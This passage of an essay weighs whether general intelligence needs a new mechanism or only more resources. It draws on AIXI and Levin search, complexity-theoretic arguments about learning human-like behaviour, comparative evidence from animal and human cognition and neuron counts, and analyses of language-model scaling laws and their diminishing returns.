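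These machines are contrived, and there are partial remedies. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks one of its hypotheses at random and acts for a while as if it were true, so that it sometimes tests the threat. But the result still matters for the resource-limit view, because the AIXI that never leaves its routine already has all the computing power it could use. It fails because of a bad starting assumption, and more computation would only help it follow that assumption more exactly.

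### What blind search costs

In 1973 Leonid Levin described a way to solve any problem whose answers are quick to check, such as finding the factors of a large number. Levin search runs every possible program and checks each one's output. Because some programs never stop, it divides its time among them instead of running them one after another. A program L bits long gets a 2^(−L) share of the time. *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) describes a version for an ordinary computer that works in rounds, doubling the time budget after each one.

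These shares determine how long the search takes. Suppose the shortest useful program is L bits long and needs T steps, including the check. In a round of B steps, it gets B × 2^(−L) steps, so it finishes once B reaches 2^L × T. Each earlier round was half the size of the next, so together they add no more steps than the last round. The whole search therefore takes 2^L × T steps, up to a small constant factor.

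Finding a 20-bit program that needs 1,000 steps takes about a billion steps, which a laptop can do in about a second. For a 1,000-bit program, 2^L alone is about 10^301. If every atom in the observable universe had carried out 10^24 steps a second since the Big Bang, they would have completed about 10^122 steps, enough to find a program of about 400 bits, or 50 characters. A 1,000-bit program is only 125 characters long, and even a compact program for training a language model has thousands of characters.

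Levin search is nevertheless optimal in the sense theorists usually care about. It takes at most a fixed multiple of the time the best program would take, however large the problem. Theorists ignore this multiple, 2^L, because it doesn't grow with the size of the problem. Levin stresses this omission in *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem* (2022), and concludes that people must have efficient and fairly universal ways of guessing built in.

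*The program is still there* (2026) considers searches for a program that reproduces a sequence, where the searcher learns only how well each candidate does. Under stated conditions, the computation needed in the worst case for any such search grows exponentially with the length of the shortest program. The paper's own system avoids this growth by working out part of each program from the structure of the sequence, but as a result it cannot find every program.

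Training a language model involves a similar trade-off. Each training step indicates how to change a trillion weights at once, whereas blind search would have to try combinations of them. But training may miss good programs that it can't reach by small steps from its random starting weights, or that the transformer can't represent.

So a simple mechanism is enough if computing power is unlimited. Provided a computer could simulate the world, this refutes the view that intelligence must in principle involve something richer than search and prediction. It doesn't establish claim (d), that no new mechanism is needed with the computers and data people could assemble, or show that transformers would approach AIXI as they grew. Genewein and colleagues see a connection between the two, since pretraining on very varied text can be viewed as a limited approximation to the kind of prediction AIXI does.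 They say this argument is neither complete nor conclusive, and that brute-force search fails in almost every realistic setting, including chess.

When computing power is limited, whether a method can produce intelligence depends mostly on its efficiency. A method that could correctly work out 100 bits of a program without searching for them would reduce the computation needed by a factor of 2^100, far more than all the improvements in computer hardware so far. *Generative AI vs. AGI* (Goertzel, 2023) argues that incrementally improving language models would not produce human-level AI with the amount of computation people can realistically get.

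### Definitions that include the limits

Legg and Hutter rejected definitions of intelligence that mention limited resources. In 1995, for example, the AI researcher Pei Wang had defined intelligence as the ability to adapt with too little knowledge and too few resources. Legg and Hutter replied that if such limits are unavoidable, a definition need not mention them, and if someone removed them, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. They added that we would not call a rat with human abilities more intelligent than a person just because its brain was smaller.

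The rat example is convincing about how people use the word "intelligence", but it doesn't address Wang's main point. Wang describes a system with a finite processor that has to respond in real time and deal with tasks nobody planned for. It can't consider every hypothesis, so it must keep deciding what to ignore, and Wang thinks intelligence consists in doing this well. AIXI never has to ignore anything, so on Wang's definition it isn't intelligent, however much reward it collects. On that definition, the "resource-limited" in "resource-limited general intelligence" is redundant, because all general intelligence is resource-limited. For Legg and Hutter, the phrase describes an agent that scores below the maximum.

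Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian's idea of bounded optimality, also from 1995, is more useful for the present dispute. It starts with a particular machine M and a set of environments E, and compares all the programs that M can run. The bounded-optimal program is

p* = the program p that maximises V(p, M, E),

where V is the performance M achieves when it runs p. Slow thinking lowers V, because the world changes while the machine computes. In a chess game with a three-minute clock, the bounded-optimal program is the one that wins most often on that computer in three minutes, even if another program would find better moves in an hour.

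An agent described as "resource-limited" may fall short because of its computer or because of its program. Suppose a perfect agent would score 100 on some set of tasks, the best possible program for a given computer would score 70, and the program it actually runs scores 50. Only the 30-point gap between 100 and 70 is strictly due to limited resources. The other 20 points are due to the program, and a developer could gain them without buying any hardware.

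Nobody knows the equivalent of the 70 for today's models, but evidence suggests that recent programs were well below it. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of about three each year. They attribute most of this to many small improvements rather than a few breakthroughs. So the programs had plenty of room to improve, but much of the improvement didn't require a new kind of mechanism.

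Resource-rational analysis, which Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths set out in 2020, applies the same reasoning to human psychology. The best way of thinking, on this view, is the one that gives the best results after subtracting a penalty for the time and mental effort it takes. Suppose a right answer is worth 10 points, a quick method is right 80% of the time after one second, and a careful method is right 90% of the time after ten. If the penalty is 0.2 points per second, the quick method earns 8 − 0.2 = 7.8 points on average and the careful one earns 9 − 2 = 7. If the penalty is 0.05 points per second, the careful method earns more, 8.5 points to 7.95. A person who makes more mistakes when the penalty for time is higher may therefore be thinking as well as their situation allows.

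On this approach, an error alone doesn't show that a system lacks a mechanism. But researchers could use the approach to excuse any error if they chose the resource limits after seeing the results. To call a model's mistakes resource-limited, they have to specify the limits in advance and predict how the mistakes will change when the limits change.

### A proof that machines can't learn to be human-like

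A second line of theory seems to rule out even an approximate solution. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) set out to prove that learning human-like behaviour from data is intractable. A problem is tractable if the time needed to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of its size, n. When n is 100, a method that takes n² steps needs 10,000, while one that takes 2^n needs about 10^30.

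"Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science" describes a hypothetical engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can draw as many error-free examples of human behaviour as she likes and use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. Each example pairs a situation, coded as n bits, with something a person might do in it. She has to find a program that fits in her computer's memory and acts in human-like ways slightly more often than chance. If 2 of the 10 possible actions in each situation were human-like, random guessing would succeed 20% of the time, and her program would have to do only slightly better. Her method doesn't have to find such a program on every attempt.

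The proof uses a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. The input consists of samples of n-bit strings, each labeled 0 or 1, with a guarantee that either some short, fast program predicts every label correctly or no program of that length does noticeably better than a coin toss. The task is to determine which is true. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that this is at least as hard as a large family of problems that almost all computer scientists expect to have no fast method.

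The argument then goes as follows:

1. Suppose Dr. Ingenia has a fast learning method that meets her modest target.
2. Give it the samples from Perfect-vs-Chance, treating the strings as situations and the labels as behaviour.
3. Run it many times, test each resulting program on fresh samples, and keep the best.
4. If a perfect program exists, the best result will very probably beat chance by a noticeable amount. If none exists, no result can.
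5. The test therefore solves Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which contradicts Hirahara's result, so Dr. Ingenia's method can't exist.

van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy", which may look human-like but will fail to match human behaviour even approximately.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, finds the mistake in the second step. Dr. Ingenia's method has to work on human behaviour, but the samples in Perfect-vs-Chance can follow any pattern a fast program could generate, including patterns no human behaviour resembles. A method that learns how people act might fail completely on these samples, and then the third step wouldn't reveal anything. Human behaviour has much structure that a learner can exploit. For example, chess players almost always make legal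 moves.

Guerzhoy also shows that the argument doesn't depend on the data being about people, so the same steps would prove that no machine can learn to tell dark images from bright ones, which a very simple program can do. The mistake is like concluding that a particular timetable can't be drawn up because timetabling is hard in general, when that timetable might have only three classes.

A defender of the proof could reply that human thought is so general that human behaviour contains every possible pattern. People can carry out any procedure with pen and paper, including encrypting a message with a secret key, and no learner could predict the encrypted text. Guerzhoy answers that nobody would expect a learner to predict it without the key, so this failure is of little interest. If the examples included the steps people wrote down, learning might become much easier. It is also not at all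 obvious that people ever carry out arbitrary procedures, rather than ones that they or others already know.

Children are a further difficulty for the proof. Van Rooij and colleagues accept, for the sake of argument, that human thought is a form of computation, which would make a child's brain a physical learning method that acquires human-like behaviour in a few years. The child starts with whatever evolution provided, but the proof also allows Dr. Ingenia to start with anything she likes. Their description of existing systems is also hard to accept, because a language model that picked at random from 100,000 tokens would match the next token in a person's writing about once in 100,000 tries, and real models do far better.

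A narrower but still important result holds. Assuming the standard conjectures about hard problems, no fast method can learn every pattern that a fast program could produce. Every practical learner must therefore favour some patterns over others, and it will do badly on data that doesn't fit them. Guerzhoy notes that nobody has proved that human behaviour is tractable to learn from data either, and the theorem leaves that question open. Success depends on what the learner assumes before it sees any data, just as AIXI's success depended on its reference machine. Human brains show that at least one workable set of assumptions exists, and that evolution could find it without trying every possible program.

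## Did human intelligence come from a bigger brain or from a new mechanism?

Over the last two million years, the brains of human ancestors roughly tripled in size. If that growth explains most of the difference between people and apes, then evolution produced general intelligence by adding resources to an existing design, which is some support for the resource-limit view. If people also evolved an operation that ape brains can't carry out, human evolution better supports the missing-mechanism view.

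### One general capacity

The psychologists Jessica Cantlon and Steven Piantadosi, in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity* (2024), argue that an increase in information capacity was enough to produce human intelligence. They define information capacity as the amount of information a mind can store, and pass between systems such as memory, attention and learning, in a given time. On their account, people have the same kinds of mental processes as other primates but can handle much more information with them. They oppose "silver bullet" theories, which treat one ability, such as grammar or understanding other minds, as the source of all the others.

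In Cantlon and Piantadosi's explanation, the number of neurons in an animal's cortex depends on how many cells start dividing before birth and how long they keep dividing, so a small genetic change in timing could increase that number. They point out that nobody has a comparable explanation of how genes would build a new module for grammar in one species alone.

If Cantlon and Piantadosi are right, other species should partly succeed at supposedly human abilities, and there is good evidence that they do. Chimpanzees use around 20 different tools. A bonobo trained with symbols could tell "Put some water in the coke" from "Put some coke in the water". In an imitation experiment, some chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys learned one-stage and two-stage solutions to a puzzle box by watching others, but only children, aged three and four, copied the three-stage solution. Cantlon and Piantadosi think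 the longer solution contained more information than the animals could take in. That fits the result, but the children may also have done better because they are more willing to copy and help one another.

People should also do better at simple tasks that need no special human ability. In one task, an animal sees three wooden objects and gets food for tipping over the odd one out. Chimpanzees needed 2,208 trials to reach 90% accuracy and monkeys 3,508, while cats and raccoons were still guessing after 4,800. Children aged three to five needed 203 trials and six-year-olds 96. Memory tasks show similar gaps. People can learn to recognise more than 2,500 new pictures in about five hours, while baboons took three to five years to learn 3,500 to 5,000.

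These gaps are hard to explain if only grammar changed. But a better learning rule would also make an animal learn faster, so researchers can't tell from the trial counts whether an animal has a better rule or greater capacity. Cantlon and Piantadosi acknowledge that capacity is difficult to measure directly because the result depends on the task. Until someone can measure it separately, researchers risk inferring an animal's capacity from the same failures that its capacity is supposed to explain.

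### Why four items matter

The most interesting prediction is that a small increase in memory capacity can produce a new kind of ability. Suppose a light flashes red, green, red, green, which we can write as ABAB. A learner that can hold only three items at once has ABA, in which no pair repeats. A learner that can hold four can notice that AB has occurred twice, replace the list with the rule "repeat AB", and apply the same kind of rule to CDCD. The learner with the smaller memory could still learn that B follows A and A follows B, and so predict the lights correctly, but it would have to start again with C and D.

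Cantlon and Piantadosi checked this with a computer model that searches for the shortest program to produce a given sequence. For very short sequences, there was generally no program shorter than the sequence itself, so even a perfect learner could only memorise them. Rules became worth finding once the model could use more than four or five items. An analogy such as "dog is to wolf as cat is to cougar" also has four terms. Children get better at holding several relations in mind at about the age when they start to understand that other people can have false beliefs. Among three- to five-year-olds, the number of relations a child could handle explained 80% of the age-related variation in false-belief test scores.

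The model shows that memory can determine whether a learner finds a rule. It doesn't show where the ability to form rules came from, because Cantlon and Piantadosi built in recursion and operations for pairing, repeating and reversing items. Without any such operation, an ape that could hold 40 items in memory would just have a longer list. Extra memory is therefore a resource like the notebook only if apes already had the operations. This makes the evidence of partial success in other species more important than the mathematics.

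A theorem they cite is weaker support than it seems. It concerns a computer whose memory grows with the length of its input, n. If the memory grows more slowly than log(log n), the computer can recognise only simple patterns, and it can't check, for example, whether a string of As is followed by equally many Bs. But for an input of a billion symbols, log(log n) is only about 5. The theorem is about what happens as inputs grow without limit, and every real brain has a fixed memory, so strictly speaking people and chimpanzees both fall below that threshold.

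### Recursion, relations and culture

In 2002 Marc Hauser, Noam Chomsky and Tecumseh Fitch proposed that the distinctive element of human language is recursion, the ability to put a structure inside another of the same kind. "It is raining" can go inside "Mary thinks that it is raining", and that sentence can go inside a longer one. Later versions of the theory focus on a single operation, Merge, which joins two units into a new unit that can be joined to others.

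People seem to look for nested structure. When researchers taught symbol sequences to Indigenous Amazonian adults, American adults and children, and macaques, all the human groups tended to treat new sequences as nested, although a simpler ordering rule fitted the training equally well. The macaques did so only after extra training. The difference is real, but it doesn't look like humans have an operation that other animals lack. Crows and their relatives did at least as well as macaques on the task, and a child's working memory predicted how often the child chose the nested interpretation. People also have trouble with more than two levels of nesting, as in "The senator the chef the mouse saw attacked laughed".

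*A bounded hierarchy framework for the evolution of syntax* (2025) argues that limited nesting still counts, so an animal that manages two levels could resemble a stage in human evolution. *Measuring hierarchical structure across hominid percussive tool-use sequences* (2026) reports that chimpanzee tool use has nested structure, and that its range of complexity overlaps that of stone toolmaking by early human relatives. A defender of Merge can answer that human limits on nesting are only limits of memory, since people can work out heavily nested sentences with pencil and paper. That is a fair answer, but it implies that memory determines much of what people can do with Merge.

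Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli proposed in 2008 that only people understand relations between relations. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the theory uses this one capacity to explain abstract thought, causal reasoning, the understanding of other minds and cultural innovation. In the usual test, an animal sees a pair of identical objects and has to choose another identical pair over a mismatched one. Many species fail, and so do many children under five. Chimpanzees tend to pass if they have learned tokens for "same" and "different", perhaps because a single token is easier to remember than a relation. Crows can pass too, so the strict version of the theory is probably wrong, unless the crows succeeded just by noticing how uniform each pair looked, which would require much less than comparing relations.

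Other theories start from social life. Michael Tomasello and others emphasise cooperation and shared attention, in which two people attend to the same thing and each knows the other is too. This would let a child learn much more from adults. But other primates can also follow a gaze and share attention, and more contact with people doesn't make an ape learn like a child. In one project, a child and a bonobo learned to use a keyboard of symbols from the age of three months. Over nine months of testing at age two, the child's utterances grew from an average of 1.91 meaningful units to 3.19, while the bonobo's stayed at 1.15. The project compared only one child with one bonobo, but the result suggests that they differed in how they learned as well as in what they were shown.

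The anthropologist Joseph Henrich puts more weight on what people learn from one another over many generations. Harvard Magazine's *What Makes Humans Smart?* describes his example of European explorers stranded in the Arctic or Australia, who couldn't find food or make suitable clothes in places where local people had lived for thousands of years. The explorers' brains were no worse, but they lacked the local knowledge. Henrich also cites evidence that larger Pacific islands had more sophisticated fishing tools. He thinks the need to store cultural knowledge drove the growth of the brain.

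Henrich's theory is compatible with greater brain capacity, but it attributes less of human ability to the brain. Suppose that in each generation a group invents five useful techniques and forgets 10% of those it knows. Its stock will settle at 50 techniques, because the group will then forget five per generation, as many as it invents. If it forgets only 1%, the stock will settle at 500. A modest improvement in learning from others could therefore multiply a group's knowledge by ten without a comparable increase in any individual's intelligence.

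### A memory for order

The most precise proposal for a new mechanism concerns the order of events. In *Memory for stimulus sequences*, Ghirlanda, Lind and Enquist (2017) collected 108 experiments in which birds and mammals of 14 species had to tell sequences apart, such as red then green from green then red. On one task, people reached over 95% accuracy within 25 trials per sequence, while pigeons took 1,000 to reach 85%. Rats can learn to tell two single stimuli apart in 10 to 50 trials but may need thousands for two sequences, so the difficulty was not in seeing the stimuli.

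Ghirlanda and colleagues suggest that animals remember a sequence as a set of traces, one for each stimulus, with no record of the order. A trace rises towards 1 while its stimulus is present and fades towards 0 afterwards. Suppose that each presentation closes 80% of the gap to 1, and that a trace halves while the other stimulus is showing. The sequence AB then leaves a trace of 0.4 for A and 0.8 for B. BB leaves 0 and 0.96, BA leaves 0.8 and 0.4, and AA leaves 0.96 and 0. If we plot each pair as a point on a graph, BB is 0.43 from AB, BA is 0.57 away and AA is 0.98 away. Animals should therefore find it hardest to tell AB from BB and easiest to tell it from AA, and experiments show that they do. Across 68 data sets, the model's predictions had an average error of 5.9%.

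Cantlon and Piantadosi use the same experiments as evidence for general capacity, but the trace model implies that more capacity isn't enough to remember order reliably. If traces never faded, AB and BA would both leave traces of 0.8 for A and 0.8 for B, so the animal couldn't tell them apart even though it would remember more. More precise traces would help, but a reliable record of order needs a separate place in memory for each position, which is a new mechanism.

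The hypothesis had little evidence from great apes until Lind, Vinken and colleagues (2023) tested bonobos in *A test of memory for stimulus sequences in great apes*. The bonobos failed to learn the order of two stimuli in more than 2,000 trials. In *Humans may not have a uniquely enhanced sequence memory*, Reindl, Seed and colleagues (2025) objected that such tasks are meaningless to animals, and designed a task in which order had a visible effect. An experimenter dropped two items into an opaque tube. If a ball of paper towel went in first, it stopped the reward from falling through. A participant who then pointed to the tube got the reward. After any other sequence, the right choice was a smaller reward elsewhere. In a second version, the experimenter fetched the reward from a separate box, so the order still predicted the reward but no longer caused it to be there.

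The causal version was easier for people. Adults were right in 81% of trials in the causal version and 69% in the other version. Children were right in 78% and 52%, respectively. The monkeys never got past training. Three chimpanzees completed the planned 300 test trials of the causal version without reaching the required standard, though one, Masindi, reached it after 324 trials. No chimpanzee completed the other version.

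Lind, Wartel and colleagues (2025), in *Results from Reindl et al. (2025) support rather than challenge the sequence hypothesis*, replied that the apes had struggled as the hypothesis predicts, and that a trace memory might account for their performance. They are right about the chimpanzees. With nobody to compare Masindi to, we can't tell whether the causal link helped, and Reindl and colleagues accept that a large gap remains between people and other animals. But the children's results are a problem for the idea that people simply have a better memory for order. Until the age of 11, children did worse without the causal link than with it, apparently because they didn't realise that order mattered. An animal might fail for the same reason. Lind and colleagues suggest a better test by comparing how hard an animal finds several pairs of sequences. A trace memory should produce a definite ranking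 of difficulty, while a true memory for order should produce little difference.

A more recent experiment suggests that storage may be only part of the difficulty. Antoun, Murugan and colleagues (2026), in *Can monkeys and apes use sequence order to resolve perceptual ambiguity?*, taught two macaques and a language-trained bonobo, Kanzi, to touch a rounded shape, then a squared one, then a pointed one. They then replaced one of the shapes with an ambiguous mixture. People tend to classify such a shape as the one that belongs in its position. The macaques got the order right in about 80% of trials and Kanzi was less accurate, but the ambiguous shape's position had no effect on how any of them classified it. The animals had learned an order but didn't use it to interpret what they saw, though a result from three animals is only suggestive.

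### Do people have the most neurons?

If capacity depends on the number of neurons, people should have more of them than other animals, at least in the cortex. Brain size is a poor guide to that number because primates pack their neurons much more densely than most large mammals do. An elephant's brain contains 257 billion neurons, three times as many as a person's, but *Genetic Mechanisms Underlying Cortical Evolution in Mammals* reports that 97.5% of them are in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain. That leaves about 6.4 billion for the rest of the brain, including the cortex.

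| Species | Neurons in the cortex (billions) |
|---|---|
| Human | 16 |
| Gorilla, orangutan | about 9 |
| Chimpanzee | about 8 |
| African elephant | 5.6 |
| Minke whale | 3.2 (older estimate: 12.8) |
| Long-finned pilot whale | 37.2 (later prediction: about 3) |

The ape and elephant figures are from *The elephant brain in numbers*. In *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex*, Mortensen, Pakkenberg and colleagues (2014) examined ten pilot whales and concluded that the species has almost twice as many cortical neurons as people do. They counted about 200 neurons per animal in thin samples and scaled up to the whole cortex. If their estimate is right, the number of cortical neurons can't explain why people are more intelligent.

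Avelino‐de‐Souza, Patzke and colleagues (2025), in *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*, cut half of one minke whale's brain into blocks, including 148 from the cortex, dissolved each block into an even suspension and counted the cell nuclei in small samples of the liquid. This different method gave 3.2 billion neurons for the whole cortex, a quarter of the older estimate for the species. The number of other cells was close to the older estimate, which makes a general failure of the method less likely. Scaling rules from related mammals predict about 3 billion neurons for the pilot whale's cortex. That figure is only a prediction, and the minke count comes from a single animal, but 37 billion now looks much too high for the pilot whale.

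People probably have the most cortical neurons, about twice as many as a chimpanzee. Among other animals, the number of neurons predicts performance less reliably. A raven has about 2 billion in its whole brain, yet crows and ravens perform much like apes on many tasks. Cantlon and Piantadosi attribute this to how densely the birds' neurons are packed. Density may well matter, but a theory is harder to refute if it allows either number or density as an explanation than if it allows only one of them.

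The human brain also has different proportions from an ape's. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers in the human cerebral and cerebellar cortex* reports that the prefrontal cortex, which is important for planning and control, makes up nearly 30% of the neocortex in humans, 17% in chimpanzees and about 10% in small primates. This difference could be a special human expansion or, as Cantlon and Piantadosi prefer, a continuation of the way ape brains change shape as they grow.

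Differences between people are harder to explain by size. Healthy adult brains vary in volume by much less than a factor of two, and volume correlates only modestly with intelligence test scores, yet some people do original mathematics and others find fractions difficult. Cantlon and Piantadosi deliberately make no claim about such differences. Cortical neuron counts vary more than volume does. *The uniqueness of the human brain* describes three studies in which the highest individual count was at least twice the lowest, and in one of them the lowest was 7.2 billion, which is below the estimate for a chimpanzee. Methods differ and some of the spread may be error, but a person with fewer cortical neurons than a typical chimpanzee would be a serious problem for any theory based on neuron number alone.

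Part of the explanation may be that tests exaggerate the differences between people, because their designers leave out questions that everyone or no one can answer. Another part may be reliability. If a problem takes 20 steps and a person gets each step right 99% of the time, they will solve it 82% of the time. At 95% per step, they will solve it only 36% of the time. Slightly noisier neurons could therefore make difficult reasoning much less reliable while hardly affecting face recognition, with no change in the brain's size or basic design.

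### Comparing brains with networks

In 2022 Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, tried to compare animals and AI systems by the total computation each carries out while learning. He calculated this as P = C × T, where C is the number of operations per step and T is the number of steps. For an animal, C is roughly the number of connections between neurons, and Cannell allows up to 100 steps per second until the animal matures. For a roundworm with 10,000 connections that matures in 100,000 seconds, this gives 10^4 × 100 × 10^5 = 10^11 operations.

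| System | Computation while learning (operations) |
|---|---|
| Roundworm | 10^11 |
| Honey bee | 10^17 |
| AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier | 5 × 10^17 |
| Cat | 2 × 10^21 |
| Raven | 2 × 10^22 |
| VPT, a system that plays Minecraft | 5 × 10^22 |
| GPT-3 | 3 × 10^23 |
| Human, by age 30 | 10^25 |

Cannell concluded that the human brain is exceptional mainly in its total computation, predicted that AI systems would become about as capable as people between 2026 and 2032, and gave a 75% chance of AGI by 2032. The forecast has held up well, considering how little most experts expected in 2022, but the argument behind it is less secure. The estimate of the brain's total computation assumes that each connection works at its maximum rate of about 100 operations per second. Using the average rate, which Cannell puts at about 1 operation per second, would reduce the total to roughly 2 × 10^23.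 That is slightly less than GPT-3's total, and nobody thought GPT-3 was as capable as an adult.

The ranking is also partly a matter of opinion, since no single test can be given to both a cat and a Minecraft program. Cannell's own list includes the computers that ran the cryptocurrency Ethereum, which performed 5 × 10^28 operations and learned nothing, so the amount of computation at most sets an upper limit on ability. The measure also leaves out whatever evolution had built into each animal by birth. And a single total can't predict which tasks a system will do well and which it will do badly. Developers have since trained models with more than 10^25 operations, and these can prove theorems that no mathematician had managed to prove but do badly at office work.

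The evidence from brains supports the general point that a learning system can acquire new kinds of ability when its capacity grows. This is a good answer to the claim that more of the same can never produce anything new. We can infer little from it about how much a language model would need to grow, because a neuron has thousands of connections and doubling the neurons in a cortex is not equivalent to doubling the weights in a network. Evolution also wasn't a controlled experiment, since childhood became longer and culture accumulated while the brain grew. AI developers similarly change their training methods along with the size of their models.

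The analogy also holds only if the design being enlarged already has everything it needs. Even if Cantlon and Piantadosi are right that people are apes with more capacity, a larger transformer could still fall short, because it may lack something that apes and even mice have. A mouse that finds food behind a box today can go back there tomorrow because its brain changed to store the memory, whereas a language model's weights don't change when someone uses it.

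Even if Ghirlanda and colleagues are right that humans evolved a new kind of memory for order, AI developers don't need to rediscover it. Transformers have always received each token's position along with the token, so they can distinguish "killer whale" from "whale killer".

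## How much ability has extra computing power bought?

Evolution left no record of what each change to the brain contributed, but AI developers can measure the effect of scale by training one design at several sizes. Researchers have done this thoroughly for text prediction, but much less thoroughly for the abilities people care about.

### The bitter lesson and the scaling hypothesis

The case for scale began as an argument from history. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), the computer scientist Rich Sutton concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that exploit computation had worked best, by a large margin. He attributed this to the falling price of computing. Researchers tend to work as if they will always have the computers they have now, so they try to improve their programs by building in human knowledge of the problem. That helps until cheaper computing lets a simpler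 program that learns or searches overtake theirs. In *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) list chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision as examples. They add that the basic methods for training neural networks existed in the 1980s but only became effective in the 2010s, with larger datasets and faster processors.

GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in May 2020, had 175 billion weights, 117 times as many as GPT-2, and much the same design. Unlike GPT-2, it could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, although nobody had trained it to do so. It inspired a bolder claim from the pseudonymous writer Gwern, who had expected diminishing returns by that size. Gwern's essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* argues that intelligence is what simple units and a simple learning rule produce when they get enough varied experience at a large enough scale.

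Gwern also suggested how size alone could produce a new ability. A network can probably memorise tens of thousands of sums in the space it would need to encode a general method of adding. If the training text contains only a few sums, memorising them is the easier solution. But there are a million ways to add two numbers below 1,000, so with enough text the memorised sums would take up more space than the method, and training settles on the method. This is a good reason to think scale can produce new abilities, but we can't use it to work out how much text or computing power a particular ability needs.

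### What ten times more compute does to prediction

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, put numbers on the effect of scale. They trained more than 400 transformers, with between 70 million and 16 billion weights, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. Then they fitted a formula to the loss, which is the average penalty for predicting the next token:

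L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

- N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens.
- E = 1.69 is the loss of an ideal predictor. It is above zero because nobody could always guess the next word.
- A / N^α, with A = 406.4 and α = 0.34, is the extra loss that comes from having only N weights.
- B / D^β, with B = 410.7 and β = 0.28, is the extra loss that comes from training on only D tokens.

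Training a model with N weights on D tokens takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations. Hoffmann and colleagues used their results to design Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. For those values, their formula for loss gives 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94.

Suppose a developer has ten times the compute and uses it to increase both the weights and the tokens by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. The second term falls to 0.056 and the third to 0.118, for a total of about 1.86. The probability the model typically assigns to the right token (strictly, the geometric mean) rises from 14.4% to 15.5%.

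Ten times the computing power lowers the total loss only slightly because most of that loss is the unavoidable 1.69. The part above that floor falls from 0.25 to 0.17, or by about 29%. Another tenfold increase takes it to 0.12, so a hundredfold increase roughly halves the loss that developers can reduce.

The benefit of extra compute also depends on how it is divided between model size and training text. A rule from 2020 was to spend a tenfold increase in compute on 5.5 times as many weights but only 1.8 times as much text. Google DeepMind's Gopher, with 280 billion weights, was too large for the 300 billion tokens it was trained on. Hoffmann and colleagues used the same compute to train Chinchilla, with a quarter of the weights and more than four times the text, and found that it did better on a wide range of tests.

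Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per weight gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers now train smaller models on far more tokens per weight, because smaller models are cheaper to run. The formula is also unreliable far outside the range of the original experiments. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that it predicted the loss of larger runs badly, and that its predictions got worse as the gap in compute grew. The calculation above shows roughly how quickly returns diminish, but it isn't suitable for forecasting the performance of a 2026 model.

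### Why loss doesn't reveal abilities

Loss is an average over every token, so the same improvement could come from better spelling or better reasoning. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord gives the example of a model trained on Wikipedia and an endless supply of nursery rhymes. Its loss would keep falling as it trained on more rhymes, but it would hardly become more useful.

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin therefore divide the scaling hypothesis in two. The weak version is that loss falls as a power law of compute, meaning that each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by the same fraction. Experiments could refute this, for instance if the loss stopped falling. The strong version is that new cognitive abilities appear, suddenly and unpredictably, as the loss falls. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin find the weak version not very interesting unless lower loss brings new abilities, and they argue that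 no experiment could refute the strong version, because its supporters don't commit to which abilities will appear or when. If a model fails at something, supporters can always say that the next one will succeed.

Some of the suddenness with which abilities appear comes from how researchers score the tests. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin take this objection from earlier work by Schaeffer and colleagues. Suppose an answer has ten digits and earns a mark only if all ten are right. A model that gets each digit right half the time will score 0.1%. At 80% per digit it will score 11%, and at 95% it will score 60%. The ability seems to appear suddenly, but counting correct digits would have shown the model improving earlier.

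The criticism is fair to anyone who promises only that something impressive will emerge, but not to a forecaster who names a test, a score and an amount of compute in advance. Most published forecasts name a test and a score but give a date instead of an amount of compute, so when they are wrong, we learn about the pace of progress but not its cause.

### The price of a higher score

Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) sets out Ord's view that scaling has worked but has required an extraordinary amount of computing power. In OpenAI's 2020 scaling experiments, halving the loss from 6 to 3 took about a million times more compute. GPT-3 and GPT-4 each took about 70 times more compute than the model before. Most of computer science considers a method that needs exponentially more resources for each equal step forward a failure, or at best brute force.

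The figure of a million is somewhat misleading because it is based on progress towards a loss of zero, which no predictor can reach. On Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, halving the avoidable part of the loss takes about a hundred times the compute, which is still a large increase but far smaller than a million.

Ord's evidence from test scores is stronger. When OpenAI introduced o1, its first reasoning model, it published charts of the model's accuracy on the AIME, a mathematics competition for very good high-school students. Accuracy rose in a nearly straight line against the logarithm of compute. In October 2025 Ord compared the slopes and found that using a hundred times more computation to answer raised o1's accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while a hundred times more reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take about 10,000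 times more reinforcement learning. In a later chart for o3, o1's successor, accuracy rose from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase, which fits this estimate.

On a line with that slope, each tenfold increase in compute adds 15 percentage points. If a score of 20% requires 1 unit of compute, then 35% requires 10, 50% requires 100, 65% requires 1,000 and 80% requires 10,000. The last 15 points account for nine-tenths of the compute needed to reach 80%.

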